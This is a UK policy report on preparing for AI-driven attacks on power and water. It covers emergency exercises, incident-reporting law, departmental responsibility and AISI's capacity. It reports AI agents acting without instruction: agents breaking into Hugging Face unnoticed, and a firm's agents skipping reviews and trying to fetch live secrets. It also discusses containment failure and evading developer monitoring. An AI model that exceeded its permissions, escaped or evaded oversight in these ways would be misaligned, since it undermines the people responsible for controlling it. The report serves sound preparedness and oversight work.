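The best-known British exercise is Cygnus, which rehearsed a severe flu pandemic over three days in October 2016. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such a pandemic and set out 22 lessons. By June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had finished acting on only eight. Officials had put much of the follow-up work aside to prepare for a possible no-deal Brexit. The government did not officially publish the report until October 2020.

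The government rehearsed a national power outage in Exercise Mighty Oak in March 2023, but has said much less in public about what it learned. In autumn 2025 it held Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise to date, which ran over three main days and involved local forums, businesses and charities as well as government departments. Officials used Pegasus to test a tool that estimates how many people an emergency would hit especially hard. A similar estimate would help in a long power cut, when responders need to find people who depend on medical equipment at home.

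Initial findings from Pegasus went into a pandemic strategy in March 2026, but the government does not expect to publish the full report until winter 2026, about a year after the exercise. The public inquiry into covid-19 had recommended publishing findings within three months. Such a delay would matter more after an AI exercise than after an influenza one, because attackers may by then be using models far more capable than the one in the exercise.

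An exercise closer to the worked scenario is due by the end of 2026. The energy department has promised to test how government and industry would respond to a sophisticated cyber attack on Great Britain's energy system, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK unveils cyber strategy to protect energy infrastructure as threats intensify* (2026). The exercise would involve the people who would have to handle the electricity half of the scenario's attack, but it might not include the water company.

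### Albiston Shadow and the War Books

The largest planned exercise, Albiston Shadow, will run for several days in 2027 alongside CMX27, a NATO crisis exercise. It will involve ministers, hundreds of officials and local responders, and the government describes it as the biggest home defence exercise for decades. It is meant to test the response to "hybrid" attacks, which are hostile acts short of open war. The government has not named the simulated threats, but they could include cyber attacks, sabotage or assassinations, according to Manx Radio's *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year*.

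Officials are updating the "War Books", the classified plans for what each department should do if the country comes under attack. The books were last updated in 2004, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. The UK had no data centres running AI models then, and many of the services in the old plans have since moved online or into private ownership. Ministers could include AI in the new books with little effort, for example by recording who may ask an AI developer to suspend a customer and what evidence the developer will require.

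Albiston Shadow would be a good test of how the government handles several attacks at once, which the Lords committee found missing. It is less suited to testing the response to an AI system acting without instruction, because players in a home defence exercise know that a hostile state is probably behind the incidents and will look for one. The organisers could correct for this by including at least one incident with no enemy behind it and timing how long the players take to consider that possibility.

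### What an AI exercise would have to test

The most relevant guidance is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. It examines loss of control, the severe form of an AI system acting without instruction. The report found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing such cases and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommends that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and rehearse them regularly. The concern came to seem less remote a year after the report's publication in July 2025, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so.

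The missing threshold would be a problem from the first hour of the worked scenario. At 06:30 a distributor's engineers see switches opening without anyone operating them. By 07:15 the water company has reported something similar, and an analyst thinks that an AI agent is choosing these actions but cannot say whose it is. An exercise should make players decide then whether to treat this as a national emergency, and should next give them information that conflicts with their decision. More homes should lose power while players wait for certainty, but players who act early should sometimes find that they disconnected a healthy network unnecessarily. Otherwise the exercise would teach them that acting early is always right.

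Exercises should also rehearse contacting AI developers, and the developers' own staff should take part, because a civil servant playing a company will probably be too helpful. When it is 09:00 on a Monday in London, it is 01:00 in San Francisco, so players should have to find a number that somebody answers. They should then have to prove that they are the British government and describe the attack well enough for the company to find the accounts responsible. The person on duty may have no authority to close those accounts. Thousands of ordinary customers, including hospitals, may also be using the same service as the attackers, so the company will want to know how sure the government is before closing any accounts.

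An exercise that ended when the company closed the accounts would rehearse only the easiest case. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They add that open models are harder to monitor because people can modify and use them without oversight. Organisers could therefore tell the players at midday that the attacks have resumed from copies of an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw.

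All of this assumes that the players can talk to each other. Most exercises take place in buildings with lights, working phones and video calls, but in the worked scenario mobile networks in the affected areas are failing by mid-morning. The Cabinet Office is upgrading a resilient telephone system at 47 government and other sites, and the Lords committee wants regular tests of backup communications. In a useful exercise, the organisers would switch off the players' normal phones and email without warning. They might also place a convincing call in a cloned voice, supposedly from the head of an electricity distributor, asking the control room to reconnect a substation. Staff would need another way to check who was speaking, agreed before the phones failed.

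## How government learns that an incident is under way

The government would hear about a large power cut within minutes, because customers phone their electricity company, the National Energy System Operator sees demand fall and reporters ask about it. It might learn much later that somebody had broken into the control systems, or that a water company in the same region was having similar trouble. Each company under attack knows part of this, and an AI developer may know more than any of them. British law requires some of these organisations to report what they know within a set time.

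### The present duty

The duty comes from the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, they cover operators of essential services in health care, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. Smaller operators are mostly exempt. An electricity distributor falls under the regulations if it could disrupt supply to more than 250,000 customers, and a water company if it supplies at least 200,000 people.

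An operator must report any incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of its service. To judge significance, it considers how many users the incident affects, for how long and over how wide an area. It must report to its sector's regulator "without undue delay" and within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The regulator then passes the information to the NCSC, which also takes voluntary reports from anyone.

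The weakness of these regulations is that they require a distributor to report an incident only if it affects "continuity". The distributor has no duty under them to tell anyone about an intruder who spends three months inside its control system learning how to turn off the power, if the intruder has not interrupted supply.

Some important organisations have no duty to report incidents under the NIS Regulations. The regulations don't cover government departments, so they did not require the DWP to report November's intrusion, although it did work with the NCSC. They don't cover food either, so British supermarkets would not have to report it under them if attackers tampered with their freezers, as happened in France. During the latest reform, MPs asked why food was excluded, and the minister Kanishka Narayan replied in a letter listed on UK Parliament's official page of the reform's papers,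 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

A separate plan might cover part of that gap. On 3 December 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that medium and large organisations would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours of discovering them and again after 28 days. The government had originally wanted every victim to report (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The new duty still needs an Act of Parliament. It would apply to a supermarket chain whose files criminals had locked, but not to the worked scenario, in which nobody has asked for money, and probably not to the freezer attacks unless they involved ransomware.

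### What the Bill would change

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the NIS Regulations to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt (10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself), medium and large firms that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of customers' electricity use. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", and ministers would set those suppliers' reporting duties later.

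The Bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. MPs considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and about a week later IBTimes UK still described it as legislation the government planned to pass. Until the new duties take effect, operators have to follow the 2018 rules.

The Bill would require an operator to send a short notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a full report within 72 hours (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). Both would go to the NCSC at the same time as the regulator. Including the NCSC could matter more than the shorter deadline, because in the worked scenario the electricity distributors and the water company have different regulators, and only the NCSC would see all four reports.

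The Bill would also widen the reporting test to include incidents that are likely to have a significant impact but have not yet disrupted the service. An operator would therefore probably have to report the intruder who spends three months in its control system. Operators would also have to consider whether an incident has compromised data. The original text mentioned only data about a service's users, but in the summer of 2026 the government proposed covering any data relating to the service. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, treats this as a broader test for everyone the Bill regulates. The change is sensible for an electricity distributor, since a stolen plan of its substations may be far more dangerous than a stolen customer list.

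The 2018 rules require a report without undue delay, and within 72 hours at most. The Bill, as it stood in August 2026, gave only outer limits, which could make reports slower because a company could comply by sending its first notification in the twenty-third hour. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed restoring "without undue delay". She also proposed requiring a final report, within a month of the full notification, that names the likely root cause.

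Data centres and IT firms would have to warn affected customers too. Suppose all three distributors in the worked scenario use the same IT contractor, and the attackers got in through it. The contractor's warning might reach a fourth distributor in time for it to cut its connection to the contractor. The August text required this warning "as soon as reasonably practicable", and Harding wanted a limit of 24 hours.

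An operator that fails to comply could face a fine of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover, according to Felix in *Building a resilient nation*. That threat gives boards a reason to take reporting seriously, but it may also encourage a company to consult its lawyers before calling the government, and so lose time in the first hour.

### Running the clock

In the worked scenario, engineers at the first distributor see switches opening by themselves at 06:30 on Monday. If they recognise this as an attack straight away, the current rules give the company until 06:30 on Thursday to report it. Under the Bill, the first notification would be due at 06:30 on Tuesday and the full one on Thursday. The water company's deadlines would be slightly later because it notices its own trouble later.

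At 09:00 on Monday, even the shorter reporting deadline is more than 21 hours away. If the companies report early, it will be because they want help. Their engineers will probably phone the NCSC long before anyone fills in a form, and an operator gains nothing by keeping quiet once its customers have lost power.

A legal duty to report matters more for companies that do not need help. Suppose a fourth distributor found the same agents in its network on Sunday night and shut them out before they reached any switches. Its staff would know how the agents got in and what stopped them, which the other three would need to know on Monday morning. But none of its customers had lost power, or were likely to once the agents were out, so the company could reasonably conclude it had nothing to report.

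If the NCSC learns of an incident, it can warn others quickly. Its Early Warning service, which tells organisations about signs of trouble on their networks, matched and sent out more than 50 million events in a year, according to techUK. The service can only pass on information that someone has already collected.

The three versions of the scenario differ in who, besides the victims, might know about the attacks. In variant (a), the US developer's staff may be able to see that a single group of accounts is attacking all four companies, hours before anyone in Britain connects the attacks. The NIS duties do not clearly require the developer to tell the British government. In variant (b), the UK data centre would have to report incidents that affect its own service, but the attacker is using that service without disrupting it. In variant (c), no developer is monitoring the open-weight copies,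 so the victims are the only likely source of a report.

Even in a full report after 72 hours, an operator may not be able to say whether AI was involved. In the DWP case, the government took four days to say publicly that it was, although officials may have suspected it earlier. Operators with fewer specialists would probably take longer.

### Near misses and new kinds of failure

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, argued in written evidence to MPs that the Bill measures incidents only by their effects. Ordinary software usually fails because of a mistake in its code, which engineers can trace. An AI system's behaviour comes from its training, so it may fail in a way that no one specified or expected. If the harm is small, the operator treats the failure as a minor fault, and another operator using the same model has to discover it for itself.

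For example, a water company might let an AI system schedule its pumps. One night the system misreads a pattern in demand and empties a reservoir. An engineer notices and refills it before any customer loses water, so the company has no duty to report the incident. A month later, on a hot afternoon, the same system empties a reservoir in another region, and nobody notices until customers have no water.

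Iqbal Mohamed, an MP, put forward amendments whose key wording matched the group's proposals, and a Commons committee debated them on 5 February 2026. The amendments would have required an operator judging whether an incident was significant to consider whether it involved a kind of AI failure new to its sector, even if staff had prevented any harm. Incident reports would have had to describe the AI systems involved. The NCSC's incident team would then have had 72 hours to share the technical details with AISI, which had no formal place in the reporting system.

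Narayan, for the government, opposed the amendments, arguing that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and did not single out any other source of risk, so naming AI would give it undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The Conservative spokesman who had introduced the amendments did not support them either and withdrew them without a vote.

Narayan's argument works better against some amendments than others. A water company cannot easily know whether its whole sector has seen a particular failure before. PauseAI UK suggested that regulators keep a shared register of known failures and that operators report whenever they are in doubt, which might produce many reports of little value. But requiring a company to describe any AI system involved in an incident it must already report, and to send a copy to AISI, would add little work. Neither requirement would force the NCSC to treat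 AI incidents as more urgent than others.

The August text of the Bill already included a near-miss duty, but only for data centres, whose reportable incidents included those that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words. If near misses at data centres are worth reporting, it is hard to see why those at water treatment works are not.

### The government's change of position in October

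Eight months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Narayan took a different view. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, he promised changes to the Bill that would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In the accompanying press release, the government said only that it would explore strengthening the Bill and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

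Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, thought the plans contained few firm commitments. She told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She considered incident reporting the most modest measure proposed, and said even that might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

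A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them happening again, and that consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) will follow. Much of the amendment's effect will therefore depend on rules that have not yet been written.

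Others thought the amendment went too far. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she is right, the amendment partly answers Polo's complaint that developers had escaped. But a power to inspect companies does not oblige them to alert the government to an incident. Officials can use this power only once they know that something has happened and which company to ask, and at 09:00 in the worked scenario they are not certain of either.

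The amendment may also cover fewer cases than its supporters expect. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, describes it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. On a narrow reading, the amendment might exclude deliberate misuse, the more familiar danger, because a criminal whose agents do what he wants has not lost control of them. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister on 24 November for an example of what the amendment would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

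HelmGuard found its own agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, says the company's defences stopped that attempt, and that a company would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all. His firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but the example is still useful. The agents did these things 50 to 100 steps into a task, so a company that was not monitoring its agents closely would not have known about them, and could not have reported them even if the law required it.

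### Making developers report

The complaint that no one in government has the full picture predates the Bill. In a 2024 paper on AI incident reporting for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that later called for emergency powers, Tommy Shaffer Shane argued that existing regulators would each see some AI incidents but could all miss novel ones. The paper recommended that the government first report incidents in its own use of AI, then find the most worrying gaps between regulators and build a central team to monitor and investigate incidents. These steps would improve the government's knowledge over months and years, but were not designed to warn it of an attack in progress.

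Alejandro Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) sets out a fuller system. He designed it for the United States and modelled it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, but a British government could adapt it.

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer must write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that releasing the model will not seriously threaten national security. The developer might argue, for instance, that the model refuses to attack industrial equipment and that the company would quickly detect and block anyone who got round the refusals. Any event that undermines the case counts as an incident, and the developer must report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency then helps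 to change the developer's safety and security procedures to prevent a repeat.

This deals with both gaps in the British system by putting the duty on the company that knows the model best and by covering near misses, since an event can disprove a claim without hurting anyone. If an agent escaped from a test and reached a water company's network, the developer would have to report it even if the water supply was not interrupted. In variant (a) of the worked scenario, the developer would have to report without waiting for the British victims to work out whose model was attacking them.

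The definition could also produce a flood of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have a billion conversations a day with a model, and that in one in ten million of them it helps with an attack when its developer had claimed it would refuse. That would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, about 20 times as many as the NCSC received about cyber attacks of every kind in the year to August 2026. Most would concern students and security researchers testing the model's limits, and officials reading so many of these might not give a serious report the attention it needed.

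The agency could ask for immediate notice only of failures that involved an essential service or an agent acting outside the developer's own systems, and receive the rest in a monthly summary. It would also have to reject cases that make only vague claims. Otherwise, a developer that claimed very little could rarely be proved wrong and would have few incidents to report, making a more candid competitor look worse.

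A harder problem is that the developer can report only what it detects. Attackers can divide their work among many accounts so that each one looks like an ordinary security test, or buy access through a reseller who hides their identity. A 24-hour reporting deadline does not help if the developer notices nothing for a week. In variant (c), where nobody is monitoring the copies, the developer might first learn of the attack from the television news.

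Reports from victims can help developers find the accounts used in an attack. The distributors could give the NCSC the times of the attacks and the internet addresses involved, and the NCSC could pass these to the large developers, which could search their records for matching accounts. A developer that found some could tell the NCSC what else those accounts had been doing, which might include attacks that other companies had not yet noticed. A duty on developers would therefore work best alongside the existing duty on operators.

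Officials could also question developers without waiting for an incident. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed that governments regularly interview staff at the leading AI companies about what their models could do and what risks worried them. Interviews can bring out concerns that fit no legal definition, such as a researcher's unease about a model that keeps looking for ways out of its test environment. But staff may be reluctant to criticise their employer to a government official, and interviews held every few months would not alert government to an attack as it begins.

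AISI already learns a lot by testing models before their release, but it needs other people's permission to do so. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from using leading American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and AISI had only recently resumed testing when Narayan spoke in October. A US administration could obstruct regular interviews in the same way. The interviews would still help in an emergency, because officials would already have a contact at each company who could find the right engineer, even in the middle of the night in San Francisco.

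## Who takes charge and what expertise they have

Once officials know that an attack is under way, they have to decide who gives the orders. Higher levels of government get involved as an emergency grows, but they never take over the whole response. For example, the distributor's engineers keep running the network even while the prime minister chairs a meeting about the emergency.

### Handovers from the control room to COBR

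At 06:30 in the worked scenario, the shift engineer at the first distributor can cut off the remote controls without asking anyone in government. The same is true if an AI is causing the attack, but the AI agent opening the switches might belong to the company or one of its contractors. The engineer would then have to shut down software that another team relies on and probably understands better. Companies can prepare for this cheaply by stating in the control room's instructions who may switch off each AI system.

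The distributor then calls the NCSC, whose specialists are good at getting intruders out of networks. AISI's staff are more likely than they are to know how a particular model behaves and whom to contact at the firm that made it. Both organisations can only advise the distributor.

Senior people from the local responders meet in a strategic coordinating group, usually chaired by a police officer. The same people would meet after a gale, and the chair needs no knowledge of AI. Geography would be a bigger problem, because the four companies probably serve several police areas. Several groups would therefore be meeting by mid-morning, each asking Whitehall for the same generators and an explanation of what had happened.

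An AI cause would matter most when central government takes over. Officials usually settle which department leads long before an emergency. But in the worked scenario, more than one department could lead, because the power failure is also a cyber attack and a problem with an AI model, and the environment department is responsible for the water supply.

COBR is supposed to resolve such overlaps. The lead department's secretary of state normally chairs it, and the prime minister takes over in the gravest cases. It has no powers of its own, so ministers act through their departments. The choice of chair still affects what the meeting discusses first. An energy secretary will want to know when power will be restored, while a security minister will want to know who is behind the attack. Both may overlook whether the AI model is still running.

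In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office is working on it with the NCSC, AISI and the department for digital policy. He does not list the energy, environment and health departments, which would have to deal with most of the consequences, though they may join later. The new National Agentic Security Unit may eventually take charge of containing runaway agents. For now, if an attack cut the power, the energy department would probably lead by default, and COBR would have to improvise the rest of the response.

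### AI and cyber policy after the 2026 reorganisation

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for both AI and cyber security policy until Burnham broke it up. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Cyber security policy went to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, though the official fact sheet does not specify where it went. Mondaq reports that the same department has also taken over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to the new business department, but the fact sheet does not confirm this.

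| Part of the worked scenario | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Water supply | Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |
| Cyber security policy | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI strategy and AISI | Cabinet Office |
| AI regulation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Verdict |
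| Technical help for the victims | NCSC, through GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary |

The security minister, Dan Jarvis, also leads a cross-government programme to strengthen cyber defences, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that she doubted whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated in separate parts of government, and worried about what this would mean for AISI and the NCSC. Her concern is reasonable. The two bodies already belonged to different organisations before July, but no minister below the prime minister is in charge of both policies any more. Jake Taylor of Filigran, a cyber security company, saw some logic in the move because the digital department already works with the telecoms industry.

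Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. No previous AI minister has been this senior. But Burnham abolished the post of technology secretary at the same time, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, and the technology secretary had a whole department to call on.

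Narayan's seat should let him hear of an emergency early and tell the prime minister directly that an AI model may be involved, but it does not let him instruct the energy department. Paddy McGuinness, deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, said that even a senior official at the centre of government has little formal power. He could call a meeting that people had to attend, talk to the Treasury about a department's money, and get the prime minister to reprimand a secretary of state. A minister without a department also depends on the prime minister for most of his authority.

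Burnham does seem willing to lend it. On 30 November 2026 he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance also reports to him. Both exist mainly to make policy, and neither was announced with a role in emergencies. If COBR met about a runaway AI agent, Narayan, Vallance or the head of AISI could each reasonably expect to brief it, so officials should decide now which of them will.

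### Whether to keep the lead department model

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its first report in July 2024, recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies and have the Cabinet Office lead preparations instead. The health department had been responsible for planning for a pandemic, but Covid-19 went on to close schools, borders and much of the economy. The inquiry concluded that one department could not prepare the rest of government for an emergency on that scale. It also found the planning structures "labyrinthine in their complexity".

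The government replied in January 2025 that it would keep the model but give the Cabinet Office a bigger role in the largest emergencies. Two of the people responsible for the system defended this decision on 16 July 2026, in the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Angela Eagle, then security minister, argued that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, and that a separate emergency body would have to prepare for every kind of emergency without specialist knowledge of any sector. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office's director of civil contingencies, thought that departments would stop treating resilience as part of their own work if somebody else was responsible for it. He described the new arrangement as "co-ownership" by the Cabinet Office.

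Eagle gave an example from her previous job at the environment department. During the war in the Middle East, a dedicated COBR committee met to discuss the war's effects, and each department examined the supply chains it knew. She held round tables with farm suppliers, learned what they might run short of, and reported this to the centre. The model worked well in her example, but that crisis unfolded over weeks, and a department with only three hours might not know whom to invite.

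Three former insiders had appeared before the same committee a week earlier. The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) of 9 July records a defence of the model that included more criticism of it. McGuinness supported the model mainly on legal grounds. Departments have the statutory powers and oversee the public bodies in their sectors, so the centre would have to work through departments unless Parliament moved those powers wholesale. He also feared that a country with a single emergency centre could do only one thing at once.

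Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, designed the National Security Council partly to remedy the faults of the lead department model. She recalled departments agreeing a position in the Cabinet Office, only for the lead department's minister to announce something quite different, usually to the others' disadvantage. She still saw no better alternative, because under the British constitution the money belongs to the secretary of state who has to account for it. But she would involve other departments, and often private companies, in decisions earlier.

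Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the model could work but did not want departments to "mark their own homework". He had seen departments assume a risk was not their concern because another department owned it. He also wanted the Cabinet Office to lead the national response to a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

The two sides disagree less than the word "abolish" suggests. Nearly everyone wants the Cabinet Office to take charge of the worst emergencies, though nobody wants it to run the response to a wildfire. They disagree about who should be accountable for preparations. The inquiry has the stronger case on preparation, because when two bodies share responsibility, each can easily assume the other has done the work. The defenders are right about the response itself, because a blackout is too late for an official to start learning how to work with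 electricity companies.

In an AI-caused emergency, Eagle's argument from expertise supports leaving the electricity to the energy department. It also supports giving the Cabinet Office the lead on the AI, because AISI is now part of it. The Cabinet Office would then be coordinating the departments while leading part of the response itself, so someone else would need to check its preparations.

The worked scenario, in which 400,000 homes lose power, may also be too small to count as a whole-system emergency. In that case, the energy department could lead under the inquiry's scheme as well as the government's. Officials could avoid this by deciding when to bring in the Cabinet Office based on the kind of emergency, not only its scale. For instance, they could agree that it takes over whenever two or more sectors are attacked at once or an AI system appears to be acting without instruction.

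### A minister and a chief officer for resilience

In its November 2026 report, the National Resilience Committee asked the government to appoint, within six months, a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. It did so because current arrangements lack the necessary "seniority", according to LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats*. A chief resilience officer would support the minister and rank as a permanent secretary, the grade of the civil servant who runs a department, as Raj reports. The prime minister would also make an annual statement on resilience.

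Lord Arbuthnot's parliamentary committee wanted an office for preparedness and resilience under a government chief risk officer, with a standing council of experts to challenge it, according to Parallel Parliament. In 2022, a joint committee of MPs and peers called for a minister of state for the resilience of critical infrastructure, as reported in The Construction Index's *Our fragile infrastructure jeopardises national security, warns report*.

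In July, Eagle had rejected the idea of a resilience-only minister. She thought that if risks were becoming more connected, it made sense for one minister to cover resilience, terrorism and serious crime, as she did. A senior fire officer had suggested a national lead agency for resilience and offered the fire service for the job. Eagle replied that some people in any structure "want more prominence for their bits".

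The former insiders were divided. De Minckwitz wanted a named minister with enough time for the job, because immediate crises tend to take attention away from resilience. McGuinness pointed out that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster had already been such a minister, and said that a junior minister could not get other departments to act without senior backing. Neville-Jones thought the choice of person mattered more than the design of the system, and remembered Oliver Letwin as a minister who had made it work.

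The committee's proposal partly meets McGuinness's objection, because it asks for a Cabinet minister rather than a junior one. The minister would probably be most useful before an emergency, for example by making the energy department and AISI agree on who contacts a developer. During an emergency, a resilience minister with no statutory powers could add little more than another speaker in COBR. The proposed chief resilience officer may be more valuable than the minister. Ministers change posts often, and Eagle was no longer security minister by the autumn, whereas an official with the rank of permanent secretary could stay for years and deal with other permanent secretaries as an equal.

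### Technical staff on call

Whoever leads the response will depend on a small number of specialists. The NCSC handled 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, or about one every four and a half days. It handled more than twice as many the year before, so it could probably handle more than 80 a year. These annual totals don't show how many it could handle in one morning, which is what matters in the worked scenario.

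McGuinness told the peers that Britain has excellent special forces, intelligence services and emergency responders, but not many of them, and that it calls on the same ones every time. AI expertise may have the same weakness. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's October statement, which is a large number for a government body. But they work on many different subjects, and probably only a few know both AI agents and industrial equipment. COBR, the NCSC and the developer would all want to talk to those few people at 09:00. They could not work through the night and then keep going the next day, so AISI would need a rota and trained deputies.

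Money is probably not AISI's main obstacle. The government gave its forerunner £100 million in 2023, and the institute is far better funded than its American counterpart. Keeping staff may be harder, because AI companies can pay far more than the civil service. According to Raconteur, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned after the July reorganisation that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

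Government departments also have some expertise. In two pilot schemes, the Government Cyber Unit used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (stores of software code) across 18 departments. People with that experience could help check a damaged system before engineers reconnect it. But they have been working on government software, and a water company's pump controls would be unfamiliar to them.

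### Contact with developers and the sharing of intelligence

Burnham's calls to developers in November show that the government has good contacts at the top of the AI industry. AISI's scientists also talk to the companies' researchers when testing models. Neither relationship provides an emergency line, which would need a duty officer at each large developer and a secure channel that both sides have tested.

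These contacts also depend on Washington. The White House lifted its ban on AISI's access to American models after Narayan lobbied against it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Narayan told MPs that the effort to retain access included a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. An American administration might well allow emergency contact even while restricting tests, since it would not want an American model to cause blackouts in an ally's cities, but it would be safer to agree this in advance.

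Intelligence agencies may have information that would help an operator or developer but be unable to share it. Lord Oates said that energy companies had told the National Resilience Committee that they see too little classified information to plan and invest properly. Neville-Jones called the habit of keeping information inside government "a serious failing". In the worked scenario, GCHQ might recognise the attackers from a secret source. The distributors would need only the addresses to block, so an official with authority to remove the secret details and release the rest should be on duty from the first hour.

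The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may make some international information sharing harder. The government's October amendments restrict sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. The alliance includes the United States, so British authorities could still warn American authorities in variant (a). Sharing details with authorities in Brazil or India might be harder if the open-weight copies in variant (c) were running on machines there.

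### Forensic skill

Investigating an AI agent means examining both the victim's network, where the NCSC has long experience, and the model's records. These may include the instructions it received, the steps it took and any messages it exchanged with other agents. The records can be very large. Mondaq reports that in the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of the agents carried out the attack. Reading every item, at one minute each, would take nearly 1,200 hours. Investigators would have to use AI to sort the material, and then make sure it had not missed anything important.

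In variant (a) the records belong to the developer, which could search them fastest but might be embarrassed by what it found. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked for similar behaviour and found comparable incidents involving its own agents. In variant (c) perhaps nobody kept records, but investigators might still recover a copy of the model from an infected machine. AISI could then test the model's behaviour, which few police forces could do.

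### Whether AISI should have statutory powers

AISI was not established by an Act of Parliament, so a prime minister can move or close it without asking Parliament. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill related to statutory powers for the institute. One of them, published by UK Parliament, would insert the institute's name next to the Information Commission's in a clause on the duties of digital service providers. Lord Birt wanted to replace the various regulators that now oversee cyber security with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend extending the rules to new sectors. The government has resisted creating a single regulator.

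A statute could give AISI a right to information in an emergency, so that its staff would not have to rely on developers' goodwill. It would also protect the institute from future reorganisations. But developers now share unreleased models with AISI partly because it does not regulate them, and they might become more guarded if it did. A sensible compromise would be a narrow power to demand information once an emergency has begun, with routine testing left voluntary. Even that power might be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and servers are all in California.

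### Local capacity

Local knowledge can matter as much as technical skill. Eagle, whose constituency is in the Wirral, recalled that NHS data early in the pandemic identified 8,000 or 9,000 people there who needed to shield at home. The real figure was three or four times as high, and local people found the others. Responders would need the same kind of knowledge in a long power cut.

Funding for local resilience forums is modest. The government has given five of them a total of £2.5 million, or £500,000 each on average, to test stronger ways of working, and each of the five now has a chief resilience officer. Giving all 38 forums in England the same amount would cost £19 million, less than half of what the government has committed to the National Agentic Security Unit.

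The National Resilience Committee wants the forums to have statutory status and sustainable funding. Hargreaves opposed separate legal status because each member of a forum already has clear duties, and he thought members would pass those duties to any new body. He may well be right, but his objection does not apply to funding more planners. A forum might also count the same people twice. Baroness Paul, a member of the committee, pointed out that the reservists one plan relies on may be needed elsewhere in the same emergency. In the worked scenario, a single volunteer could be a council's driver, an army reservist and a water company's engineer, and no forum can tell this from its own list.

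## What existing UK law allows ministers to order

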